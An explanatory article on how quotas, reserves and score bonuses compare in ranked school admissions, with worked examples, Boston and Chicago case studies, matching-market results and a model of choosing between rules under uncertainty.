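# Quotas and Score Adjustments in Ranked Selection: How They Compare in School Admissions

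## What are quotas and score adjustments, and what are they for?

Schools, universities and employers often choose people by ranked selection. They give each applicant a score, sort the applicants from highest to lowest, and offer a fixed number of places to those at the top. The score may be a single test mark or a sum of several parts, such as school grades, test results and an interview rating. The cut-off is the lowest score that wins a place. It depends on the number of places and the applicants' scores, so applicants usually learn it only afterwards.

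If one group tends to score lower than another, selecting from a single ranked list can leave it with far fewer places than its size would suggest. Quotas and score adjustments are two common remedies. A quota fixes the number or share of places that go to a group. A score adjustment changes applicants' scores before ranking, according to their group or circumstances; the simplest kind adds a few points. Both remedies are forms of affirmative action, which *Affirmative Action Policies for Top-k Candidates Selection* (Mathioudakis, Castillo and colleagues, 2020) describes as a temporary intervention to raise the representation of an under-represented group.

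### One list, two groups

Suppose twelve people apply for six places. Eight belong to group B and four to group A.

| Rank | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score | 95 | 91 | 88 | 86 | 84 | 80 | 79 | 77 | 74 | 71 | 68 | 66 |
| Group | B | B | B | A | B | B | A | B | A | B | A | B |

The first six applicants are admitted. The cut-off is 80, so the group A applicant with 79 is rejected. Group A makes up 33% of the applicants and gets 17% of the places. The mean score of those admitted is 87.3. The examples that follow apply other rules to the same twelve applicants.

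A group's disparity is its share of those selected minus its share of the applicants. For group A that is 16.7% minus 33.3%, or −16.7 percentage points. A disparity of zero is statistical parity, which here would mean two places for group A.

Mathioudakis and colleagues measure the gap differently, by subtracting one group's selection rate from the other's. One in four A applicants succeeds (25%) and five in eight B applicants do (62.5%), so the gap is −37.5 percentage points. Both measures are zero in the same cases, but anyone comparing figures from different studies needs to check which measure each one used. Gale and Marian (2023), in *Explainable Disparity Compensation for Efficient Fair Ranking*, extend the idea to traits that come in degrees, such as income. They put incomes from $0 to $200,000 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the average income is $40,000 (0.2) in the whole pool and $100,000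 (0.5) among those selected, the disparity is 0.5 minus 0.2, or 0.3.

The two groups' average scores, 81.5 for B and 76.75 for A, are closer than their success rates. This is typical of selection from the top of a list, and a modest difference in averages matters more when a school is more selective. For example, two large groups might have scores that follow bell curves of equal width, with averages half a standard deviation apart. A cut-off one standard deviation above the higher average admits about 16% of the stronger group and 7% of the weaker one, a ratio of 2.4 to 1. Raising the cut-off by another standard deviation increases the ratio to about 3.7 to 1.

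New York City's specialized high schools show the pattern on a large scale. Those that use the city's admission test make offers in descending order of score, according to New York City Public Schools' *Specialized High Schools* page. For entry in fall 2026, 26,123 eighth-graders took the test. Black students made up 17.2% of test-takers and 3.5% of those who received offers, according to the Journal of Blacks in Higher Education's *Data Shows Significantly Low Black Student Admissions*. About 3% of Black test-takers (140 students) received an offer, compared with roughly 15% of all test-takers.

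Disparity counts only applicants. *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* (2020) points out that some students never take an admission test because of its cost or other barriers. These students cannot apply to a school that requires one. A school can therefore reach parity among its applicants while a group is still underrepresented there compared with the city.

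### Why groups score differently

Quotas and score adjustments are partly a response to unequal preparation. Children from different backgrounds attend schools of different quality and grow up in different neighbourhoods, and both affect what they have learned by the time they apply. The OECD (2026), an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, tests 15-year-olds in its PISA survey. In 2025, advantaged students in its member countries scored 85 points higher in science than disadvantaged students. For scale, the OECD equates a 28-point fall in reading with about a year and a half of learning. Yet OECD figures show that socio-economic background accounted for only 12% of the variation in science scores within countries. The groups overlap heavily, and many disadvantaged students outscore advantaged ones.

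A test can also understate what some applicants can do. *Bias in Evaluation Processes* (2023) describes several ways this could happen. Coaching raises scores more than it raises ability, and richer families buy more of it. A time limit penalises candidates who need longer to understand a question, for instance because they are reading in a second language. Marking each answer only as right or wrong gives no credit for partial understanding, which can also work against the disadvantaged group.

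Retaking adds to the distortion. Many American colleges "superscore", combining an applicant's best result on each section across several sittings. *Best vs. All* (2021) raises the concern that groups retake tests at different rates. If luck on the day moves scores up or down with a standard deviation of 30 points, someone who takes the test three times and reports the best total will score, on average, about 25 points higher than someone of equal ability who takes it once. *Effort Matters in Score-Based Admissions* (2026) adds that students who can afford several attempts may guess more boldly because they can try again.

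Comparing averages is not enough to tell the two causes apart. If a test underrates a group, its members should do better at college than others with the same score. Friedman, Sacerdote and colleagues (2025), in *Standardized Test Scores and Academic Performance at Ivy-Plus Colleges*, studied first-year grades at several of the most selective American colleges. Students from less advantaged schools earned about the same grades as others with equal SAT or ACT scores, or slightly lower ones. Marini, Westrick and colleagues (2019), in *Differential Validity and Prediction of the SAT*, studied more than 223,000 students at 171 institutions for the College Board, which owns the SAT. The SAT and school grades together slightly underpredicted women's college grades. They overpredicted those of men, under-represented minorities and students with less-educated parents.

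This is fairly strong evidence against the simplest version of the complaint, at least for these tests. But both studies include only students who enrolled, and both rely on college grades being a fair measure. If money worries or a poor fit with the college lower a student's grades as well as the earlier test score, the comparison won't detect the effect.

Researchers also disagree about what makes a test biased. The psychologist Anne Cleary defined a test as biased if its predictions of a group's later performance are systematically too high or too low. In 1973 Nancy Cole proposed asking instead whether people who would succeed if selected have the same chance of selection in each group. A test can pass on Cleary's definition and still fail on Cole's, because every test is imprecise. Some capable people fall below any cut-off, and a larger share of them do so in a group whose average is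 lower. *Predictive validities* (2009) reports a 1988 calculation in which adding the SAT to high-school rank raised the proportion of wrongly rejected Black applicants from 0.17 to 0.28, while the proportion for White applicants stayed at 0.13. *Predictive validities* also quotes a report on the GATB, an American job-aptitude test, which warned that without some score adjustment the test would screen out Black candidates, "some of whom could have performed satisfactorily on the job".

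The purpose of a quota or score adjustment depends on why a group scores lower. If a test understates the group's ability by a known amount, extra points correct the error, and a selector who cares only about ability should want them. If the scores are accurate, a quota or bonus needs another justification, such as social mobility, a diverse student body or unfairness in earlier schooling.

### Kinds of quota

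A minimum quota guarantees a group at least a certain number or share of the places. A maximum quota limits how many places a group, usually the advantaged one, can take. Jefferson County, Kentucky, has used both at once, requiring its elementary schools to give between 15% and 50% of their seats to students from the area with the most beneficiaries of affirmative action (Che, Grenet and He, 2025, *Allocating Students to Schools*). Terms vary between papers. Sirguiado and Xie (2026), in *Credibility in School Choice*, for example, use "quota" for a school's total number of places and "majority quota" for a cap.

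A reserve is a softer kind of minimum. The selector offers the set-aside places to the group first, and others may take any the group leaves unfilled. Suppose a school with 100 places wants 20 students from a group, but only 15 people from that group apply. With a cap of 80 on everyone else, five places stay empty. The school cannot meet a strict minimum of 20. With a reserve of 20, the 15 get in and the remaining five places go to other applicants.

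Hafalir, Yenmez and Yildirim (2013), in *Effective affirmative action in school choice*, proposed reserves because caps can harm the students they are meant to help when students choose among several schools. Che and colleagues retell an example by the economist Fuhito Kojima. School X has two places and school Y has one. Two majority students like X best, a minority student likes Y best, and all three get their first choice. If X caps majority students at one, the majority student it turns away applies to Y, outranks the minority student there and takes the place. The minority student ends up at X. The cap makes both of these students worse off and nobody better off. A reserve of one place at X would do no harm, since no minority student was applying there.

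Hafalir and colleagues proved that, under the standard procedure for matching students to schools, replacing a cap with a reserve of corresponding size leaves every student at least as well off. Compared with no policy, a reserve can still hurt some minority students through similar chains of displacement, but in simulations minority students did better on average.

For a single selector, a quota amounts to separate cut-offs. In Mathioudakis and colleagues' definition, scores stay as they are, and the selector sets one cut-off for the group the quota covers and another for everyone else, so that the group makes up a chosen fraction of those selected. The idea is old in testing; *Best vs. All* cites a 1971 proposal for a lower cut-off for minority applicants.

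### Kinds of score adjustment

A score adjustment keeps one cut-off for everyone but changes the scores that are ranked. A flat bonus adds the same number of points, *b*, to the raw score of every applicant in the group, so an applicant with a raw score of *s* is ranked at *s* + *b*. Economists often call such a bonus a priority. Gale and Marian describe one that Paris has used, which gives disadvantaged students extra points in high school admissions.

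The size of a bonus can also vary with an applicant's degree of disadvantage. Gale and Marian multiply the full bonus by the applicant's value on a scale from 0 to 1. If the full bonus is 10 points and the scale is the share of low-income pupils at the applicant's school, someone from a school where that share is 60% gets 6 points, and someone from a school where it is 5% gets half a point. This avoids a cutoff that gives the full bonus to applicants who just qualify as disadvantaged and nothing to those who just miss. Gale and Marian allow only additions, because people would see a deduction as a penalty, although adding five points to every A applicant's score produces the same ranking as subtracting five from every B applicant's.

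A more thorough adjustment is to replace each applicant's raw score with their percentile within their own group, then merge the lists. Someone who beat 90% of group A ranks level with someone who beat 90% of group B, whatever their raw scores. Mathioudakis and colleagues cite work on this approach for cases where scores from different groups are not comparable at all. Ranking within groups assumes that the whole difference between them is irrelevant to the choice, while a bonus can make up for part of it.

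### Changing the weights

A selector can also change the scoring formula for all applicants. Most admission scores are weighted sums, and a group that lags on one component may lag less on another. Suppose one applicant has 90 for grades and 70 on a test, and another has 80 and 84. With equal weights, they score 80 and 82. If grades count for 70% and the test for 30%, they score 84 and 81.2, so the first applicant now ranks higher.

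Mathioudakis and colleagues treat this as a separate family of policies because the formula uses no information about anyone's group. They note that such policies have been somewhat effective in Chile. But the new weights also help every advantaged applicant with good grades and a weak test score, and they do little for a group that lags equally on every component. Dropping the test altogether is the extreme case, with a weight of zero. This allows schools to consider people who could not take the test, but *Dropping Standardized Testing for Admissions Trades Off Information and Access* stresses that schools must then rely more on the rest of the application.

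### Parity as a goal

Much of the research on fair ranking uses statistical parity as its target. Gale and Marian chose it because it is easy to explain and requires no theory of where the bias comes from. Not requiring a theory is also a weakness, because parity concerns only how many applicants from each group are admitted. A school could achieve it by filling group A's share of the places by lottery among A applicants, regardless of their scores.

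Parity also conflicts with other ideas of fairness. Many people think that nobody should lose a place to someone with a lower score. In the example, parity requires selecting a second A applicant, who scored 79, over a B applicant who scored 80, so a selector cannot satisfy both principles. Cole's standard, equal chances for those who would succeed, can require a third result. Gale and Marian cite a proof that common measures of fairness cannot be satisfied together, even approximately.

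In practice, researchers who design such policies trade parity off against the quality of those selected. *Towards Data-Driven Affirmative Action Policies under Uncertainty* (2020) looks for the bonus that makes this sum as small as possible:

(fall in the average score of those admitted) + λ × (gap in admission rates)

The gap counts as positive whichever group is ahead, so overshooting is penalized too. Mathioudakis and colleagues use a similar formula, but they measure quality by how students perform after admission. The number λ sets how large a drop in the average score is acceptable in exchange for a smaller gap. If λ is 20, closing a gap of ten percentage points is worth a two-point drop. The selector has to choose λ, and admissions data cannot determine what it should be.

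## When do a quota and a bonus select the same people?

A school that has decided how many places a group should get can reach that number with a quota or a bonus. If it is the only school choosing and knows every applicant's score when it sets the rule, both methods admit the same people. The earlier example with twelve applicants shows why.

### One school, one group and a known list

Suppose the school guarantees group A two of its six places. It admits the two best A applicants, who scored 86 and 79, and the four best B applicants, who scored 95, 91, 88 and 84. The only change from the single list is that the A applicant with 79 replaces the B applicant with 80.

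Suppose the school gives every A applicant four extra points instead. The A scores become 90, 83, 78 and 72, and the top six scores on the new list are 95, 91, 90, 88, 84 and 83, which belong to the same six people as before. Any bonus between 1 and 10 points has this result. With less than 1 point, the A applicant with 79 stays behind the B applicant with 80. With more than 10, the A applicant with 74 passes the B applicant with 84, and group A gets three places instead of two.

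A quota and a flat bonus select the same people whenever they admit the same number, *k*, from group A, because neither rule changes the order of applicants within a group. A quota leaves scores unchanged, and a flat bonus raises every group A applicant's score by the same amount. Under either rule, the school admits the top *k* applicants from group A and fills its remaining places from the top of group B.

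To find the quota that matches a bonus, the school counts the A applicants whom the bonus admits. To find the bonus that matches a quota, it needs the lowest admitted score and the highest rejected score in each group. The bonus has to lift the last admitted A applicant above the best rejected B applicant. It must not lift the best rejected A applicant above the last admitted B applicant. So:

(best rejected B) − (last admitted A) < bonus < (last admitted B) − (best rejected A)

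In the example this gives 80 − 79 < bonus < 84 − 74. If there are no ties, some bonus always selects the same people as the quota, because in each group the lowest scorer admitted ranks above the highest scorer rejected. In a large pool, neighbouring scores lie close together, so the range is narrow, and with thousands of applicants each quota corresponds to practically a single bonus.

Mathioudakis and colleagues prove the same result for smooth score distributions, where each rule amounts to a pair of cut-offs on raw scores. If A applicants get a bonus of *b* points and the cut-off on adjusted scores is *t*, B applicants need a raw score of *t* and A applicants need *t* − *b*. Under a quota, the school sets the two raw cut-offs directly. If it sets them at *t* and *t* − *b*, it selects the same people, so the gap between the cut-offs equals the bonus.

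A school that admits a tenth of its applicants reaches statistical parity by taking the top tenth of each group, so a bonus that achieves parity must equal the difference between the two groups' 90th percentiles. For the bell curves described earlier, with equal widths and averages half a standard deviation apart, that difference is half a standard deviation whatever share of applicants the school admits. If one group's scores were more spread out, the required bonus would change with that share. Ranking applicants by their percentile within their own group selects the same people as a quota proportional to each group's size, because both take the same top fraction of each group.

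In their study of a Chilean engineering degree, Mathioudakis and colleagues used the equivalence to avoid testing quotas separately. They searched for good bonuses and marked the corresponding quotas on the same curve. When the pool is known, a bonus and its corresponding quota select the same students, so the quality of those students gives no reason to prefer either rule.

### What "two reserved places" means

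A rule that reserves two places for group A is incomplete unless it also specifies the order for filling reserved and open places. One A applicant, with a score of 86, would win a place without help, and the filling order determines whether that person uses up a reserved place.

If the school fills the reserved places first, they go to the group A applicants who scored 86 and 79. The four open places then go to the highest-scoring remaining applicants, who all belong to group B. If the school fills the open places first, they go to the applicants who scored 95, 91, 88 and 86, one of whom belongs to group A. The two reserved places then go to the group A applicants who scored 79 and 74.

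| Rule | A applicants admitted | B applicants admitted | Matching bonus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No reserve | 86 | 95, 91, 88, 84, 80 | less than 1 |
| Two reserved places, before the open ones | 86, 79 | 95, 91, 88, 84 | 1 to 10 |
| Two reserved places, after the open ones | 86, 79, 74 | 95, 91, 88 | 10 to 20 |

Provided enough members of the group apply, the number of places the group gets depends on when the school fills the reserved ones. If the school fills them first, the group gets the number reserved or the number it would have won from a single list, whichever is larger, so a small reserve may change nothing. If the school fills them last, the group gets the full reserve plus any open places its members win.

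Dur, Kominers and colleagues (2018), in *Reserve Design*, proved that the number a single school admits from a group never falls when an open place becomes a reserved one, or when a reserved place is moved behind an open one. Filling reserved places later can help the group because its strongest applicants can take open places first, leaving the reserved ones to members who need them. If the reserved places are filled first, the strongest applicants use them up, and the group's weaker applicants have to compete for the open places.

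India fills open places first, as its courts require. Aygün and Turhan (2023) show in *The Over-and-Above Implementation of Reserve Policy in India* that this "over-and-above" rule is the only one that satisfies three principles. The first is that the highest scorers take the open places, whatever group they belong to. The second is that no one loses a place to a lower scorer from the same group, and the third is that no reserved place stays empty while an eligible member of its group is waiting. The first principle nearly states the filling order, so the result is more useful as a description of the rule than as an argument for it.

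The over-and-above rule also guarantees a higher cut-off for open places than for reserved ones, which the authorities in charge of technical college admissions had asked for. Filling reserved places first does not guarantee this. If the school in the example filled a single reserved place first, that place would go to the A applicant with 86, while a score of 80 would be enough for an open place.

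### Boston's walk zones

For more than a decade, Boston kept a large reserve that had almost no effect. In 1999 the city stopped using race to assign children to schools. Some residents wanted to return to neighbourhood schools, and others wanted families to keep a citywide choice. As a compromise, the school committee gave children living in a school's "walk zone" first claim on half its seats, rather than all of them as before. According to the official policy, reproduced in *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston* (Dur, Kominers and colleagues, 2013), the committee stopped at half because full priority would limit the choices of everyone else, including families with no school in their zone.

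Boston ranked children by lottery number, apart from the walk-zone priority and another for siblings, and it filled the walk-zone seats first. *Reserve Design* illustrates the consequence with a school that has 100 seats, 100 applicants from its walk zone and 100 from elsewhere. Each group holds 50 of the 100 best lottery numbers, so with no reserve the school would admit 50 children from the walk zone. If it reserves half its seats and fills them first, the 50 walk-zone children with the best numbers take the reserved seats. The other 50 have worse numbers than the best 50 outsiders, who take every open seat, so the school again admits 50 from the walk zone. If it filled the open seats first, it would admit 75 from the walk zone, 25 to open seats and then 50 to reserved ones.

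To see how closely the real system followed this pattern, Dur and colleagues reran Boston's assignments for 2009 to 2012 under other rules. They kept families' stated preferences and the original lottery numbers. This is a fair test, because Boston's procedure gave families no reason to misstate what they wanted. For the 8,333 applicants to the first kindergarten year, the results were:

| Rule | Share assigned to a walk-zone school |
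|---|---|
| No walk-zone priority | 46.2% |
| Half the seats reserved, filled first | 46.6% |
| Boston's actual system | 47.2% |
| Half the seats reserved, filled last | 54.8% |
| Walk-zone priority for every seat | 57.4% |

Reversing the order to fill open seats first would have moved the result about three-quarters of the way from no priority to full priority. Boston's 50% reserve had the same effect as a reserve of only 5% to 10% under that reversed order.

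Using a separate lottery for the open seats would have fixed only a small part of this. Walk-zone children who missed a reserved seat would no longer compete for the open seats with the same bad lottery numbers, but applicants from outside the zone would still outnumber them. In the rerun with two lotteries, the walk-zone share reached only 48.4%, and slightly more children got no school.

According to Dur and colleagues, Boston had not meant to weaken the reserve, and debates about school choice had not dealt with filling order until the researchers raised it. When they published their findings during a citywide review in 2012–13, supporters of neighbourhood schools were upset to learn that the reserve had been ineffective. Supporters of choice wanted to keep the filling order or abolish the reserve. The superintendent, Carol Johnson, proposed abolishing the reserve because it had not worked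 as intended and a new system would soon limit families to schools fairly close to home anyway. The change took effect for the 2013–14 school year.

Confusion about reserves extends beyond Boston. In *Reversing Reserves*, Pathak, Rees-Jones and Sonmez (2020) tested 1,013 members of an American survey panel and found that many misunderstood how reserves work, which can lead people to support policies that serve their own interests badly.

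### Chicago's four tiers

Chicago's selective high schools reserve places for students from each of four neighbourhood tiers. Since 2009 the city has assigned neighbourhoods to these tiers using an index of social and economic conditions, with Tier 1 the most disadvantaged. At first each school filled 40% of its places by score alone and reserved 15% for each tier. In 2012 the city changed these shares to 30% and 17.5%.

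*Explicit vs. Statistical Targeting in Affirmative Action* (Dur, Pathak and Sönmez, 2016) shows that the order in which a school fills its places can favour one tier even when all tiers have equal reserves. To admit as many tier 1 students as possible without changing any reserve, a school would fill the places reserved for tiers 2, 3 and 4, then the open places, and finally the places reserved for tier 1. When it filled the open places, the strongest candidates from the other tiers would already have reserved places, while all the tier 1 candidates would still be competing.

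Dur and colleagues call a filling order "tier-blind" if swapping the tiers' labels would make no difference. The school must then fill the same number of reserved places from each tier before the first open place, between any two open places, and after the last. A tier-blind order can still favour a tier. Filling all the open places first is the best tier-blind order for tier 1 if that tier has the fewest applicants at every high score, and the worst for tier 4 if that tier has the most. Chicago uses this order, so tier 1 gains something beyond its reserve even though the rule doesn't single it out.

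The assumption about tier 1's scores held clearly at the six most competitive of the city's ten selective schools and less exactly at the other four. Dur and colleagues also estimated the effect directly, by rerunning the 2012–13 admissions, in which the ten schools had 4,025 places:

| Filling order | Tier 1 students admitted |
|---|---|
| Tiers 2 to 4, open places, tier 1 | 875 |
| Open places, all tiers (Chicago's order) | 751 |
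| All tiers, open places | 712 |
| Tier 1, open places, tiers 2 to 4 | 709 |

Tier 1 had about 704 reserved places, so its students won almost no open places under the last two orders. Chicago's order gave them 39 more places than the opposite tier-blind order. Dur and colleagues judge this difference comparable to tier 1's gain from the larger reserves of 2012.

An earlier paper, *Designing for Diversity in Matching* (Kominers and Sönmez, 2013), found that filling Chicago's open places last in 2010–11 would have changed who held 771 of 4,270 places, or 18%. But many of those changes would have moved students from one selective school to another. The number of places held by tier 1 students would have fallen by 91, from 773 to 682. That drop is larger than the 39 places in the later study, probably in part because schools had more open places in 2010–11, so the order in which they filled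 them mattered more.

Every Chicago applicant belongs to exactly one tier, so a school could in principle replace its reserves with a separate bonus for each tier. At Payton, the most competitive school, the last student admitted from tier 1 had 801 points out of 900 and the last from tier 4 had 892. To match the reserves there, tier 1 applicants would need a bonus about 91 points larger than tier 4 applicants. At King, one of the least competitive schools, the cut-off was 650 for tier 1 and 714 for open places, so the gap between tiers 1 and 4 was at most 64 points. A single set of citywide bonuses therefore could not reproduce the reserves at both schools.

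### Several schools choosing at once

Boston and Chicago both match students to many schools at once. Each student lists schools in order of preference, and each school ranks students by its own rule, which may include a bonus or a reserve. A match is stable if no student would rather attend a different school that has an empty place or has given a place to someone with a weaker claim to it.

The usual way to find a stable match is deferred acceptance. All students apply to their first choice. Each school provisionally keeps its highest-ranked applicants, up to its capacity, and rejects the rest. Rejected students apply to their next choice, and each school chooses again from its new applicants and the students it had kept. The process ends when there are no more rejections.

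A bonus at one school can therefore affect students at another. Suppose three schools, Oak, Elm and Ash, have one place each. Ana (78 points) and Bea (79) belong to a minority group, and Carl (80) does not. Ana prefers Oak, then Ash. Bea prefers Elm, then Oak. Carl prefers Oak, then Elm. With no bonus, Carl gets Oak, Bea gets Elm and Ana gets Ash.

Oak now gives minority students five extra points:

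1. Ana, with 83 points at Oak, displaces Carl.
2. Carl applies to Elm, which gives no bonus, and displaces Bea by 80 points to 79.
3. Bea applies to Oak, where she has 84 points, and displaces Ana.
4. Ana goes to Ash, where she would have gone anyway.

Bea and Carl have both dropped from their first choice to their second, and nobody has gained. Another procedure would not help, because this is the only stable match once Oak gives the bonus. The same thing would happen if Oak reserved its place for minority students instead, so the bonus and the reserve are still equivalent here. Both harm a student they were meant to help.

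Kojima (2012), in *School choice*, proved that in some situations affirmative action even leaves every minority student worse off under any procedure that produces a stable match. The earlier example, in which a cap kept the only minority student out of a first-choice school, is one such case. Kojima found the same flaw in top trading cycles, an alternative in which students in effect swap their claims to places.

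Replacing the cap with the minority reserve that Hafalir and colleagues proposed prevents the harm in that earlier example, but it doesn't help Bea, because minority students do want the place at Oak.

Feng and Liu (2022) report in *On the Asymptotic Performance of Affirmative Actions in School Choice* that, under deferred acceptance, caps and reserves of corresponding size give different results only if some school has too many majority applicants and too few minority ones. Such a mismatch becomes very unlikely as the number of schools grows. But the proof assumes that reserved places become a tiny share of all places, so it provides little evidence about a city like Chicago, where schools reserve 70% of their places.

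None of these results shows how often such harm occurs. *The Demise of Walk Zones in Boston* gives an example in which adding a walk-zone seat at one school reduces the number of children in walk-zone schools across the city from six to five. In *Reserve Design*, Dur and colleagues prove that if all schools favour the same group, converting one open place can reduce that group's total by at most one place. In their Boston reruns, larger reserves put more children in walk-zone schools, with no sign of the problem. But counting places would miss a loss like Bea's, because she still has a place, but at a school she likes less.

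Kitahara and Okumura (2026), in *School Choice Problems with Priority Adjustments*, avoid Kojima's result for bonuses by relaxing the definition of stability. Each school keeps two rankings, one by original score and one with the bonus added. A rejected student has a valid complaint only if they rank above an admitted student in both. More assignments therefore count as stable, including some that are better for students.

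Their method starts from the result of deferred acceptance with the bonus. It finalizes the assignments of students at schools that nobody else is trying to enter, removes those students and runs the procedure again for the rest. This creates no valid complaints. In the example, Ana's place at Ash becomes final. After she is removed, Carl can return to Oak and Bea to Elm. Ana has no valid complaint because she outranks Carl at Oak only with the bonus.

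Kitahara and Okumura prove that, under this method, if a larger bonus makes one of its intended beneficiaries worse off, it must make at least one other better off, though most of the group could still lose. The method also makes the bonus less of a guarantee, because a student can lose a place to someone with fewer points. Carl gets the place at Oak with 80 points even though Ana has 83, which would be hard to explain to Ana's family. Kitahara and Okumura also build on a procedure devised by the economist Onur Kesten, which, unlike deferred acceptance, sometimes rewards students for misstating their preferences.

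Some high schools in China give bonus points to only a limited number of students from weak middle schools, so someone has to decide who receives them. In *Who gets the bonus?*, Dur, Kesten and colleagues found serious flaws in how this works in practice. They propose letting the selection rule determine the recipients, and show that this can be combined with deferred acceptance without losing stability.

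Even with several schools, an official can translate a bonus into quotas, but only after seeing the bonus's results. The official would count how many minority and majority students each school admitted under the bonus and set those numbers as its quotas. The original match would still be stable, because the order within each group has not changed. But there may be other stable matches, and deferred acceptance might choose one of those instead.

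### Conditions for the equivalence

A quota and a bonus are certain to select the same people only under these conditions:

- One school is choosing, or each school's applicants are the same under both rules.
- The school knows the applicants' scores when it sets the rule. With an uncertain pool, a quota fixes the number admitted from the group and a bonus does not.
- Each applicant belongs to only one group. Overlapping groups need further rules about who counts towards which quota.
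- The quota specifies a filling order.
- The bonus is the same for everyone in the group. Suppose a sliding scale gives 1 point to the A applicant with 79 and 8 points to the one with 74, whose school is poorer. They now have 80 and 82, so their order has changed, and no quota based on raw scores would admit the second applicant ahead of the first. Changing the weights of grades and tests can reorder a group in the same way.
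- Enough members of the group apply to fill the quota, or the quota is a reserve, whose unfilled places go to others.
- The school has a way to break ties, as Chicago does by putting the younger student first. Even then, an exact match may be impossible if both groups have ties at their cut-offs.
- Everyone who receives an offer accepts it. About 95% did so at the Chilean engineering programme, but many schools have to go to a waiting list. Suppose the A applicant with 86 turns down the offer. Under a two-place minimum, the next offer goes to the A applicant with 74. Under a four-point bonus, it goes to the B applicant with 80.

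## Which works better when the applicant pool is not known in advance?

Schools usually announce their admission rules before anyone applies. They can estimate from past years how many members of a group a bonus will admit. But if the new applicants score differently, a quota and a bonus that used to select the same people will select different ones.

In the earlier example with twelve applicants, a 5-point bonus for group A admits two applicants from group A, and so does a reserve of two places filled first. The school might announce one of these rules and then find that the A applicants all score 6 points lower or 6 points higher than expected, while the B scores stay the same.

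| Group A's scores | A admitted with the 5-point bonus | A admitted with the reserve | Bonus that would match the reserve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80, 73, 68, 62 | 1 | 2 | 7 to 16 |
| 86, 79, 74, 68 (as expected) | 2 | 2 | 1 to 10 |
| 92, 85, 80, 74 | 3 | 2 | less than 4 |

The bonus fixes the gap between the two groups' cut-offs at 5 points and lets the number of A applicants vary. The reserve holds the number at two and lets the gap vary. No single bonus admits exactly two A applicants in all three cases, because it would have to be above 7 and below 4. (If the A scores rose by 12, the reserve would admit three, since it is only a minimum.)

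In practice, the gap between tiers' cut-offs varies a lot from year to year. *Adaptive Priority Mechanisms* (Çelebi and Flynn, 2024) lists five years of cut-offs at Payton, a Chicago school. Tier 4's cut-off was 91 points above tier 1's in 2013, 58 points above in 2014 and 123 points above in 2017. A bonus fixed at 91 points would have admitted more tier 1 students than the reserve in 2014 and fewer in 2017.

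A change in the test can also change the effect of a bonus. Vietnam adds points to the university entrance scores of disadvantaged applicants. In 2017 the exam was unexpectedly easy, and the public reacted angrily when some top scorers missed a place at the university they wanted. An easy exam bunches scores near the top, so the same bonus moves an applicant ahead of many more rivals. In Paris, Gale and Marian report, a badly calibrated bonus gave one high school an intake that was 83% low-income, against a goal of 40%.

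### Steady numbers or higher scores

Each rule admits four A applicants over the two years. The reserve admits two each year, while the bonus admits one in the weak year and three in the strong year. In the weak year, the bonus admits a B applicant with 80 instead of an A applicant with 73, a gain of 7 points over the reserve. In the strong year, it admits an A applicant with 80 instead of a B applicant with 84, a loss of 4. The bonus is 3 points ahead overall because it admits more A applicants when group A scores well. Çelebi and Flynn call this the positive selection effect. The reserve's advantage is the guarantee effect, the benefit of admitting a steady number of A applicants.

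They weigh the two effects in a model of one school with minority and majority applicants. The school tries to maximize its utility:

utility = S + γ(x − βx²/2)

The symbols in the model are:

- *S* is the sum of the admitted students' scores, which run from 0 to 1.
- *x* is the number of minority students admitted, as a fraction of all applicants.
- γ (gamma) is the value the school puts on admitting the first minority student, on top of that student's score.
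- β (beta) sets how fast this value falls. Once the school has admitted *x*, one more minority student is worth an extra γ(1 − βx). Çelebi and Flynn call β the school's risk aversion.
- κ (kappa) is the minority share of applicants. Minority scores are spread evenly from 0 to 1.
- ω (omega) is the score of every majority applicant. The school does not know it when it sets the rule.
- Var[ω] is the variance of ω, a measure of how uncertain the school is.

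A quota of *Q* admits *Q* minority students whatever ω turns out to be. With a bonus of α, minority applicants need a score above ω − α, so the school admits κ(1 + α − ω) of them. The best quota and the best bonus admit the same number on average, so the difference between them comes entirely from the fluctuation:

advantage of the bonus = κVar[ω] − (κ/2)(1 + κγβ)Var[ω] = (κ/2)(1 − κγβ)Var[ω]

The positive selection effect is κVar[ω], and the guarantee effect is subtracted from it. Fluctuations in the number of minority students admitted do harm partly because each additional one has a lower score than the last, so the extra students in a strong year add less to the total score than the missing ones would have added in a weak year. Fluctuations also reduce the value of diversity, because one more minority student adds less when there are already many.

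Suppose minority students make up 30% of applicants (κ = 0.3), γ is 0.5, and ω is equally likely to be 0.78 or 0.82. The variance is then 0.0004. If β is 4, the school values additional minority students until they number a quarter of all applicants. If β is 10, it stops at a tenth. For every 1,000 applicants, the best rules of each kind admit these numbers of minority students:

| | Quota | Bonus, ω = 0.78 | Bonus, ω = 0.82 | Advantage of the bonus |
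|---|---|---|---|---|
| β = 4 | 131 | 137 | 125 | 0.000024 |
| β = 10 | 84 | 90 | 78 | −0.000030 |

The bonus works better at β = 4 and the quota works better at β = 10. They work equally well when κγβ = 1, which here means a β of about 6.7. More uncertainty widens the gap between the two rules but never changes which one is better.

The choice makes very little difference in this example. At β = 4, the bonus's advantage totals 2.4 points, on a 100-point scale, for every thousand applicants. If ω varied five times as widely, the advantage would be 25 times as large, or 60 points.

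A larger minority group favours the quota, because the number admitted under a bonus then varies more. Uncertainty about the group's size also favours the quota, provided the school can set the exact number after learning how many have applied. Çelebi and Flynn derive this for hospitals that divide scarce supplies between health workers and other patients. In the example, if κ were equally likely to be 0.2 or 0.4, the quota and the bonus would tie at a β of 6.

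All this assumes that the school fills the reserved places first. If it fills them last, the number admitted from the group rises and falls with the group's scores, much as it does under a bonus. In the example with twelve applicants, a school that fills two reserved places last admits two A applicants in the weak year and three in each of the other cases. In the model, a quota of *Q* filled last selects the same people as a bonus of *Q*/κ, although this depends on minority scores being evenly spread. Filling reserved places first therefore suits a selector who wants a predictable number.

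### Prices and quantities

The economist Martin Weitzman analysed a similar choice in 1974, in which a regulator wants a firm to produce something useful but does not know what production will cost. If the regulator sets a price, the firm produces more when its costs are low, which saves money, but output is unpredictable. If the regulator orders a fixed quantity, output is predictable, but the firm must produce that amount even when costs are high.

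A bonus is like a price because it fixes how many points the school will give up to admit a minority student, and the scores then determine how many get in. A quota is like an order for a fixed quantity. Çelebi and Flynn show that their formula is the same as Weitzman's once the corresponding terms are matched.

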